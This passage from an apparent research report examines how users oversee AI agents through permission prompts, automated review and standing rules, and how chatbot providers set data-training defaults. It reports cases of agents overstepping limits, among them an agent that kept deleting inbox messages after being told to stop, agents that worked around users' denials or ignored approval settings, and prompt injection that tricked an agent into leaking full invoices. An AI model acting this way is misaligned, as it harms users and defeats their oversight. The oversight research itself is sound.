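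Other features of the study also made the task easier than it would be in real use. Participants knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was blatant. Real overreach can look like ordinary work. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

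Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify making automated review the new default, and it designed the comparison itself. Willison (2026), an independent developer whose post is also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, readily accepts that people tire of confirming actions. But he points out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have largely stopped attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

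Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were working on their own projects, so the data avoids the main weakness of the experiment. However, they also chose their own approval mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Neither percentage describes ordinary use, because flagged sessions are unusual.

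### Why 97% proves little

Most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless, so a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of it, and an approval rate of 97% is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users stop 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the rest. The table compares these users with three hypothetical reviewers who each see 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

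| Reviewer | Share of requests approved | Dangerous commands approved | Dangerous commands per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 97.0% | 97 | 1.0 |
| Stops 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of the rest | 97.0% | 86 | 0.9 |
| Stops every dangerous command and nothing else | 99.9% | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who refuses at random has the same approval rate as the one based on real data, and the perfect reviewer has a higher rate than either, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer screens commands. Review lowers the share of dangerous commands only if people refuse them more often than harmless ones. In this example, the difference in refusal rates is too small to help much. About 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1 in 1,000 before review.

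This calculation combines a 13.6% rate from paid testers in a laboratory with a 3% rate from real users that covers refusals of every kind. The share of dangerous commands is an assumption. For comparison, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, but that category includes sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless.

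The assumed share of dangerous commands affects how many are approved, but it hardly changes the percentage by which review reduces that share. As long as dangerous commands are rare, these rates make them about 11% less common among approved commands than among requested ones. At the 5% detection rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, the reduction is only about 2%.

The refusals are just as hard to interpret. In the example, users refuse about 3,000 commands, of which only 14 are dangerous. The other refusals are not necessarily mistakes, because a user may refuse a safe command that takes the work in the wrong direction.

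### What people mean by "Allow" and "Deny"

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some looked at only part of the request, such as the file name. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

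The same practitioners had fairly firm views about different kinds of agent action. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, 76.6% scrutinised requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. Many website visitors have no such definite views about cookies. But people don't always act on their views when an agent asks for approval. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing whether the result ran and shipping it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages are a better guide to what practitioners think they should do than to what they do when busy.

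An approval can also be provisional. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, and 52.3% said they checked the result at the end. A developer who clicks "Allow" may therefore be letting the agent continue for now and planning to make the real decision when the work is finished.

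Usage data from early 2026 fits this account. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Part of the pattern could have other explanations. Users have fewer occasions to interrupt an agent that waits for their approval, and people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

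Reviewing an agent's work afterward works only if people notice the mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

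"Deny" is ambiguous in a different way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents normally try another approach when a user blocks one, which is helpful if the user objected only to the first. But a user who clicks "Deny" when an agent asks to open a password file may object to opening that file or to any solution that needs the password, and the click doesn't show which.

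A permission can also allow more than the user wants done. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permissions but gone beyond the task, so this kind of overreach is hard to prevent with permissions alone. People also don't reliably catch overreach when a prompt shows it to them. In an experiment with a simulated assistant, Yan (2026) found that participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

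### Commands without their effects

Even a careful reader needs the prompt to contain the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing access to files. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses with no known damage.

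The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). The prompts showed commands but not what the commands would do to the user's files, so even a careful reader may not have known what they were approving. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside that script. Even a standard command for building a program can run hidden code from a component that an attacker has tampered with, and that code might read the user's passwords.

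These reports also provide evidence on whether visible harm teaches people to answer prompts better. Where the report made clear whether and when users noticed the harm, they noticed at once in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. That is much faster feedback than people get about tracking. But it often came too late to help, since 40% of the harm with a known outcome could not be fully undone. The 83% is probably too high, because people who never notice a problem don't report it. According to Zhong and colleagues, the unnoticed cases were mainly silent thefts of passwords and keys, which security researchers reported on the victims' behalf.

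Public reports can't show how common such damage is, because people are more likely to report a dramatic loss than a correct file edit. The user's review was also a factor in fewer reports than model errors (168) or failures of the software's own safeguards (218), so better prompts would have addressed only part of the problem.

The missing information matters more when the user can choose "Always allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to email a financial report. If the user permanently allows the email tool, the agent can later send any attachment to any address without asking. The paper's alternative lets the user limit the permission to certain files and recipients. In a test, 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary design. The test was small and the researchers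 were evaluating their own system, but it suggests that some people who keep clicking "Allow once" don't want to be asked every time. They may find the permanent option too broad.

### Telling people the consequence

A permitted action can also complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hostile note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the file contains the full invoices.

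In a test of whether more information would help, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
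| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Between the first version of the prompt and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of legitimate ones fell by only 6, so people were better at telling the two apart. In the earlier warning experiment, by contrast, participants who had to wait ten seconds refused harmless and risky requests alike. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is uncertain because only 20 people saw each version. The plausible effect ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

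Even with the shortest prompt, volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The two groups had different tasks and worked under different conditions. Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, and the volunteers had nothing to do except review them. They had much more reason to look for danger than a developer who meets one dangerous command in 1,000 while trying to finish a program.

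If reviewers with the best prompt kept the same error rates when only 1 request in 1,000 was dangerous, they would refuse almost 190 harmless requests for every dangerous one they stopped. At 33 seconds each, answering 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. Detailed prompts therefore make more sense for a few important actions than for everything an agent does.

### Shopping and browsing

Consumers seem to want a prompt before an agent makes a purchase. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In their own study, 15 people imagined themselves as particular shoppers and judged how far an agent could go, most often answering "confirm first". Their judgements depended on whether the shopper could return the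 item, how the price compared with the shopper's usual limit, and whether the product information settled the shopper's main concern.

This needn't conflict with developers switching prompts off. A purchase takes one prompt, which can state the price and the seller, while a programming task may take dozens of prompts about commands that are hard to read. But the shoppers were imaginary and no money was spent, so the answers can't show how carefully people would read the confirmation once these purchases became routine.

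Watching an agent can help people avoid traps on websites. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, gave 22 people tasks on imitation shopping, video and social media sites, each containing one dark pattern. Participants did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could pause or reject its actions. When a harmful box was already ticked, 33% avoided the trap on their own and 80% did so while overseeing the agent. With confusingly worded questions, the figures were 45% and 82%.

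This result is probably partly due to the agent, which had stopped to ask for confirmation on both of these tasks when the researchers tested it alone. Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention to the path it had taken and made them less aware of the dark patterns. The rate at which they avoided unnecessary account registration fell from 40% to 25%, but only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

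People did much worse when an attacker had secretly manipulated the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use such agents for everyday and professional tasks. One group saw a single notice at the start, modelled on cookie banners, and very few of them noticed anything wrong. A constant reminder helped somewhat, and an alert that interrupted the task helped more, but most people still missed the manipulation. Many were concentrating on finishing the task. The alert helped most where people could check the agent's work quickly, as with a cover letter or a search result, and much less with travel bookings and email, where checking took more effort.

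## Data-use settings in AI products

A permission prompt stops an agent until the user answers, but most data-use settings apply from the first conversation without waiting for an answer. A user who never opens the settings menu has in effect accepted the provider's default.

AI developers usually train their models on users' chats by default. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policies and help pages from six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to do this. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in Amazon's chatbot that the company might keep users' interactions to develop its AI models.

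Business customers typically get the opposite default. Companies have lawyers who read contracts, so this may mean providers expect well-informed customers to refuse. But companies also have trade secrets and client records to protect, so an individual who understood the terms equally well might still agree.

### The training switches

The table shows the main settings that controlled whether data from personal accounts was used to train models in late 2026. Its sources include OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

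| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the switch | "Improve the model for everyone" | "Keep activity" | "Help improve our AI models" |
| Starting position | On | On for adults, according to King and colleagues | New users choose at sign-up; existing users saw it switched on in a 2025 pop-up |
| How to turn it off | Settings, then Data controls | Gemini Apps activity | Settings, then Privacy |
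| How long the provider keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, in the ordinary history | 18 months by default when on; 72 hours when off | Five years when on; 30 days when off |
| What turning it off does not undo | It protects only new conversations | Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | Old chats stay in finished models and in training that has already started |

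Even when a user turns off the training setting, some of their conversations can be used for training. If a ChatGPT user rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a Gemini user sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files and any data from connected apps. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" on bad medical advice probably wants to report the advice, and may not realise they are also sharing everything they told the chatbot about their illness.

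Several products also have more than one data-use setting. ChatGPT's voice mode has its own, and so does Codex, where "Include environments" controls the use of extra material from the user's programming projects. Opting out in ChatGPT does not change the Codex setting. Google does not use recordings of spoken conversations with Gemini to improve its services unless the user opts in, but the transcripts of those conversations fall under a separate setting, "Keep activity", which is on by default. In Europe, Google's legal basis is consent for the recordings and legitimate interest for training on the transcripts.

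### What a refusal costs

A ChatGPT user can turn off training and keep their chat history. In Gemini, turning off "Keep activity" also stops new chats from appearing in the user's activity, disconnects Google Workspace apps such as Gmail, and removes the remote browser that Gemini uses for longer tasks. Because Gemini users lose far more by opting out, leaving the setting on is much weaker evidence of a preference in Gemini than in ChatGPT.

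When a user turns "Keep activity" back on, Gemini regains access to the apps they had connected before. Someone who only wanted their chat history back may thus give the agent access to their email again.

Claude's switch controls both training and retention. A user might be happy for Anthropic to train on a conversation this month but not to keep it for five years, and the switch doesn't allow that. They can keep the conversation out of future training by deleting it afterwards, but they have to remember to delete it.

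### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Unlike the other five developers, Anthropic trained on Claude conversations before autumn 2025 only if the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that the company would now ask every user of its consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations. The change applied only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions.

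Existing users saw the question in a pop-up about the new terms. It had a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a training switch that was on by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticised the size of the switch, the cheerful wording ("You can help...") and the faint "Not now" button. It argued that the design broke European law, under which a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service.

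In its announcement, Anthropic stressed that users could change the setting at any time. It also said that their data would make Claude better at coding and reasoning and its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations. Users could put off the decision for a few weeks, but then had to choose before they could continue using Claude. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gave the deadline as 28 September, which Anthropic later moved to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

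The legal criticism applies only if Anthropic relied on consent. King and colleagues found that every developer whose policy referred to the GDPR claimed a legitimate interest in collecting data, a legal basis that does not require consent. Still, Anthropic described users as choosing to "allow" training, which sounds much more like consent than a right to object.

The pop-up's colours make it less reliable as evidence of what users want, but its single button is a bigger problem. The button accepted the new terms and also confirmed the training switch in whatever position it was in. A person who pressed "Accept" with the switch on may have wanted to help improve Claude, or may have missed the switch while trying to get back to work. People who turned the switch off before accepting showed their preference much more clearly.

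Anthropic asked everyone who kept using Claude whether their conversations could be used for training. OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default from the start, as The Decoder pointed out, so its design asked users less and attracted less attention. If regulators and journalists object only when a company asks users to choose, providers have a reason to set defaults without asking.

### Objecting to Meta's training in Europe

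Meta's dispute in Europe was mainly about what people had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The company planned to start training its models on 27 May 2025, using adult users' public posts. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so Europeans who disliked the plan had to object, either by filling in a form or by making their posts private.

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the objection form covered only what the person had published, so it did not stop Meta from using a friend's public photograph of them. A separate form covered posts by others and was open to people without an account, but anyone using it first had to know or suspect that they appeared in somebody's posts.

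Meta had postponed an earlier version of the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened. In May 2025, the DPC reported that Meta had since made the objection form easier to use, given users longer notice and notified all of them in both years. The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked (Euronews, 2025). Regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg advised people to object if they did not want their posts used.

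A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop the training before it began. It argued that data is hard to retrieve once it is in an AI model, Heise's *Urgent decision* reported. The court refused on 23 May. After a preliminary review, it found no breach of the GDPR or the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the judges gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

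The ruling shows that an opt-out can support the lawfulness of training, at least on a preliminary view, but not that the people who stayed silent agreed. An Icelandic government notice on Island.is told users that Meta's processing would be "deemed approved" if they did not object. Under legitimate interest, silence did not have to count as approval for the processing to be lawful, and there is little reason to count it as approval when estimating what people want. Some silent users will have been content, while others will have overlooked the notification or started the form and given up.

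The consumer organisation's argument about retrieval also applies to chatbots. According to Anthropic's instructions, opting out does not remove a user's data from models already trained on it. A person who discovers the setting after a year can protect their later conversations, but can't withdraw the data they contributed during that year. If the setting were off by default, the provider would miss out on some data during the same delay, but the user would lose nothing.

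### What the switches reveal about users

To tell agreement from inertia, a researcher needs to know how many people leave each switch at its default. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic explain on their help pages how to use the switches, but don't report there how many people do. King and colleagues expect that most users won't opt out unless a provider clearly prompts them. This is plausible because it is based on general research into defaults, but they did not measure it for chatbots.

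A single opt-out rate would not be enough to show what users want either. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of users leave training on when it is on by default. If 60% would also turn it on when it is off by default, Goldin and Reck's formula implies that 75% of consistent choosers, who pick the same setting under either default, prefer to allow training (0.60 / 0.80). If only 5% would turn it on, 20% of consistent choosers prefer to allow training (0.05 / 0.25), and three quarters of all users follow the default. The same 20% opt-out rate is therefore compatible with either broad support or broad opposition among consistent choosers.

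Anthropic may be able to make a rough version of this comparison, because it has run Claude under both arrangements. It would need the share of users who opted in before the change and the share who left the switch on afterwards. The two groups would not be strictly comparable, because earlier users had to find the opt-in themselves while later ones saw a pop-up, and agreeing now also means five years of retention. A provider could make a cleaner comparison by randomly setting the switch on or off for new users and publishing the share in each group who end up with it on.

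Such an experiment would still have to check whether people understood the question. King and colleagues doubt that users know what they are agreeing to, but they studied documents and did not interview or test users. They repeatedly found that the main privacy policy left out important facts that appeared in secondary notices and help pages. For ChatGPT alone, they had to consult six documents. They also observe that companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary ones. If trained researchers found it hard to piece this information together, most users are unlikely to have done so.

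The names of the switches do little to help users choose. "Keep activity" sounds like a choice about saving history, so someone could reasonably turn it on to find old chats without realising that Google would also train on new ones. King and colleagues object to "Improve the model for everyone" because it presents a benefit to the company as a favour to other people, which may make refusal feel selfish. They did not test whether the wording affects what users choose, but the French banner experiment suggests it could, since far more people refused when the buttons mentioned tracking. A provider could test this by comparing the present label with a plainer one, such as "Let us train AI on your conversations".

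A short quiz could test whether users know if the training setting is on, whether people may read their chats, and what happens to old conversations if they turn the setting off. The last question would probably be the hardest because providers differ. For example, Anthropic stops using stored chats in future training runs, while OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations.

### When a chatbot's memory reaches an agent

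Memory lets an assistant use facts from a person's earlier conversations in later ones. In ChatGPT, the memory controls are under "Personalization", away from the training switch. King and colleagues found that memory was on by default in 2025. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no new memories and is not used for training, but it can still use existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off at the start.

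Memory also has different consequences once an agent can act on it. In August 2026, Anthropic merged the memory of the Claude chatbot with that of Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who plans a conference in chat and later asks Cowork for a budget. Cowork already has the city, the speakers and the number of guests. This is convenient, but something a user told the chatbot while asking for advice may later shape a document that Cowork writes for their manager.

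The memory shared by Claude chat and Cowork is on by default for personal accounts. For business accounts, administrators decide whether to offer it, and each user then has to turn it on. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*, users can't keep the two memories separate on one account unless they turn memory off. No setting lets a person have the chatbot remember them but not the agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that Cowork can run tasks on a user's own machine, so combining access with accumulated knowledge matters more there than in a chat window.

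Anthropic's Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics to memory unless the user opts in, and it then shows a notice each time it saves one. The notice lets users compare their choice with its results. Someone who opted in so that Claude would remember a gluten allergy may change their mind when they see that it has saved a note about their depression. Users can't make this comparison with the training switches, because they don't see which of their conversations enter a training run.

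A user's choice about training can also come to cover products they weren't using when they made it. Anthropic's setting covers chats, coding sessions and data collected through its browser agent. If a user left the setting on in 2025 while thinking of essays and recipes, it also applies to the pages the agent reads when they later start using it. The company's July 2026 policy update added details about multi-step tasks and connected apps. Users can change the setting, but they have to realise that their earlier choice now covers more.

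Whether Anthropic may train on a document also seems to depend on how Claude reaches it. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connectors, which let Claude read services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation. Data collected through the browser agent has no such exclusion, so Anthropic may apparently train on the same document if Claude reads it in a browser tab. Few people would guess that this choice affects training, because it looks like a matter of convenience.

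### Other people's messages

Most of what is in an inbox was written by other people. When a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a friend, Google also processes the friend's personal data, and in Europe it cites legitimate interest as its basis. Under its notice, Google may also save information from connected apps and use it to improve Gemini. When Gemini operates an Android app, it takes screenshots that can include anything visible there. If the user leaves "Keep activity" on, Google may use those screenshots to improve its services, and human reviewers may see them, including any private messages from friends that they show.

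A friend whose message a user shares with an assistant has never seen the user's data-use setting, so that setting is not evidence of what the friend wants. Google asks its users to upload only content they have permission to share, but few users will ask every correspondent for permission before requesting a summary. Google accepts objections through its help centre, and Meta has a form for people without accounts, but to use either, the sender would first have to find out that an assistant had read the message.

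Asking an inbox's owner a clearer question about training doesn't show whether the people who sent the messages would agree. A provider can avoid needing their consent by excluding such messages from training, as Anthropic largely does with connector content. The senders' privacy then no longer depends on whether the recipient finds the right setting.

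## Standing rules that allow, ask or forbid

A standing rule lets the user decide in advance whether an agent may take a type of action, such as deleting files. The software applies that decision each time the agent tries, just as a training switch applies one decision to every later conversation. The usual options are "allow", "never" and "ask". With "ask", the user gets a permission prompt each time.

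People who face dozens of prompts in an afternoon stop reading them, so it seems sensible to have them set a rule about deletion once, before they are busy. Programmers already use such rules, though often very broad ones, when they let whole classes of shell commands run without a prompt.

A rule binds an agent reliably only if software outside the model checks every tool call, because the model may not follow an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop.

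In short tests, models follow clear written rules. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three models given explicit policies scored between 97% and 100% at deciding when to act and when to ask. Without such a policy, ten models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where at least two of three computer-science students thought the model should not. A written rule therefore removes a lot of guesswork, even when the model applies it itself.

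### Ways to write a rule

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by how users set their permissions. The counts add up to 22 because one system accepts both plain language and fixed options.

| How the user sets the rule | For example | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | "Delete files": always, once or never | 5 |
| Structured rules | Allow payments to airlines below €300 | 2 |
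| Plain language | "Let it see my calendar for July" | 6 |
| Security labels | Mark a folder as private, so that its contents can't reach a public website | 3 |
| A program | Code that inspects each action and decides | 1 |
| No rule from the user | The system predicts permissions from the task | 5 |

Fixed options are quick to set but coarse. Structured rules are more precise, but users may have to learn a special notation to write them. Plain language avoids both problems, but something has to translate it into formal rules. *AC4A* (2026), by Sharma and Grossman, accepts requests such as "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A language model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before it takes effect. But permissions can overlap, so if the user removes one, the agent may still have access through another, and the user has to notice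 this.

A plain-language rule against deleting things also has to cover every tool that can do so, whatever the tool is called. Yan had a language model classify 120 tools by type of action, using their names and descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the model repeatedly classified ten deliberately difficult tools, its labels for five of them varied between runs.

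Michael and Roesner identified three common aims in the proposals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same input. Every proposal pursued at least one of these aims, but none fully achieved all three. Of the twelve that saved users work, five also enforced rules with ordinary code and two gave rules a formal meaning, but none did both.

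Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Only one tried to protect data from the agent's own provider. A rule that keeps an agent from emailing a document to strangers therefore usually doesn't limit what the provider may do with that document.

Commercial products do better at letting people change their minds, but the five agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 offered few options between frequent prompts and review by a model. The options did not always work as labelled. When the researchers expressed a clear preference by setting Claude's permission for email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw an old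 session's access to files.

### An experiment with four rules

Yan tested whether ordinary people control an agent better when they write their own rules. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, including attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling and read the user's private messages.

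One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. Another group of 44 had automated review. Yan had asked a model in advance which actions to let through. The model allowed eight, all of them necessary, and left the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, for the participant to decide.

Before the day began, the remaining 35 participants set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each of the four, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never", with nothing preselected. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

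| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. In Yan's statistical model, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than people with automated review. Only the 20-point gap remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in the other two groups, and a high share did among people who wrote their own rules.

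The rules saved about seven prompts per person, but five of these were for harmless actions that Yan had left outside the categories, so participants' own choices saved only about two. The rules did not clearly save time, because setting them took about half a minute. Compared with approving every action, the plausible effect ranged from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people would set the rules only once.

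### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants set 140 rules. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants were therefore still prompted for most of the decisions that the rules could have settled. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about (67%). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

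People answered prompts differently when their own "ask" rules triggered them than when they were asked to approve every action. Rules that mostly say "ask" therefore can't be assumed to work about as well as asking every time. The group asked about every action saw the same seven overreach requests and approved 40% of them. For reading private messages, the approval rate was 35% in that group and 74% among people whose own rule had triggered the prompt.

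Part of this gap may come from who saw the prompts. People with a "never" rule would probably have refused, but their rule blocked the action before they saw a prompt. This can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of overreach in this group went ahead even when we count everything that the rules allowed or blocked automatically.

The study can't show why people approved more. Setting a rule may have felt like a precaution and made the later prompt seem like a formality. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

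Approving overreach is not always a mistake, however, because Yan defined it by what the task required, and people may welcome help they did not ask for. Thirty-one rule-setters saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them approved the call. In eight of the 12 scenarios in Pochampally's study where the proposed action went beyond the user's request, most of the student panel thought the agent should go ahead.

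### Stating a preference and committing to it

Yan therefore also compared the outcomes with what participants had said they wanted. Before the day began, participants looked at two examples in each category and said whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. The outcomes matched these answers about 75% of the time when people approved every action and 74% under automated review. They matched no more often when people wrote their own rules. The estimated match rate was 3 percentage points below automated review, with a plausible range from 11 points lower to 4 points higher.

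Some preferences were hard to express as rules. In 66 cases, a participant gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and in 53 of these they then chose "ask". This is reasonable, because someone who would let the assistant pay a necessary fee but not buy an extra they never requested can't express that in one rule about spending.

Other participants had a clear preference but did not turn it into a matching rule. In 22 cases, a participant gave the same firm answer to both examples, either "automatically" or "never". Participants chose the matching rule in only 11 of these cases, and chose "ask" in nearly all the others. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule that settles future cases.

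Private information is the clearest example. Nothing in the simulated day required access to it, so a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts without blocking anything useful. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which made sense because they could not know that no useful request would come. When the requests arrived, 15 of the 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

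Some of these approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example later chose an "ask" rule and then saw a prompt for the matching action. Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but the wording had also changed. The earlier question about financial accounts included the phrase "which you didn't ask it to open", while the prompt described the action as "Read your recent bank transactions". Without that phrase in the prompt, someone who objects mainly to uninvited access would find it harder to act on that objection.

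Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-setting group alone. This is a weakness, but probably not a serious one. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, only 16 of whom set rules, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was slightly larger than in the full sample, at 25 percentage points.

The setting is a bigger limitation, since the whole study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, messages or accounts. People might set firmer rules when protecting their own inbox, or learn after a week of prompts which requests they always refuse. Two examples per category also give little evidence of what someone wants. And the four categories were so broad that many people may have chosen "ask" only because no narrower rule was available.

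### Approvals with limits

Narrower rules might make it easier for people to commit. ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues describe in *Options, Not Clicks*, builds such rules from the user's answers to prompts. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each tool call in four steps:

1. A language model describes the call by its source (where the information comes from), its destination, whether the data is sensitive, and its effects, such as reading, writing or deleting.
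2. Ordinary code checks the description against the user's firm prohibitions. If the call breaks one, ConLeash blocks it, whatever else the user has approved.
3. The code then checks the user's earlier approvals. If one of them covers the call, it runs without a prompt.
4. Otherwise, the user sees a prompt with several options, such as approving one file or everything in its folder. A lasting approval becomes a new rule.

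An approval covers a call only if the call stays within its limits on all four features. Suppose the approval has limits *S*, *D*, *T* and *E*, and the new call has source *s*, destination *d*, sensitivity *t* and effects *e*. The approval covers the call only if:

*s* ≤ *S*, *d* ≤ *D*, *t* ≤ *T* and *e* ⊆ *E*

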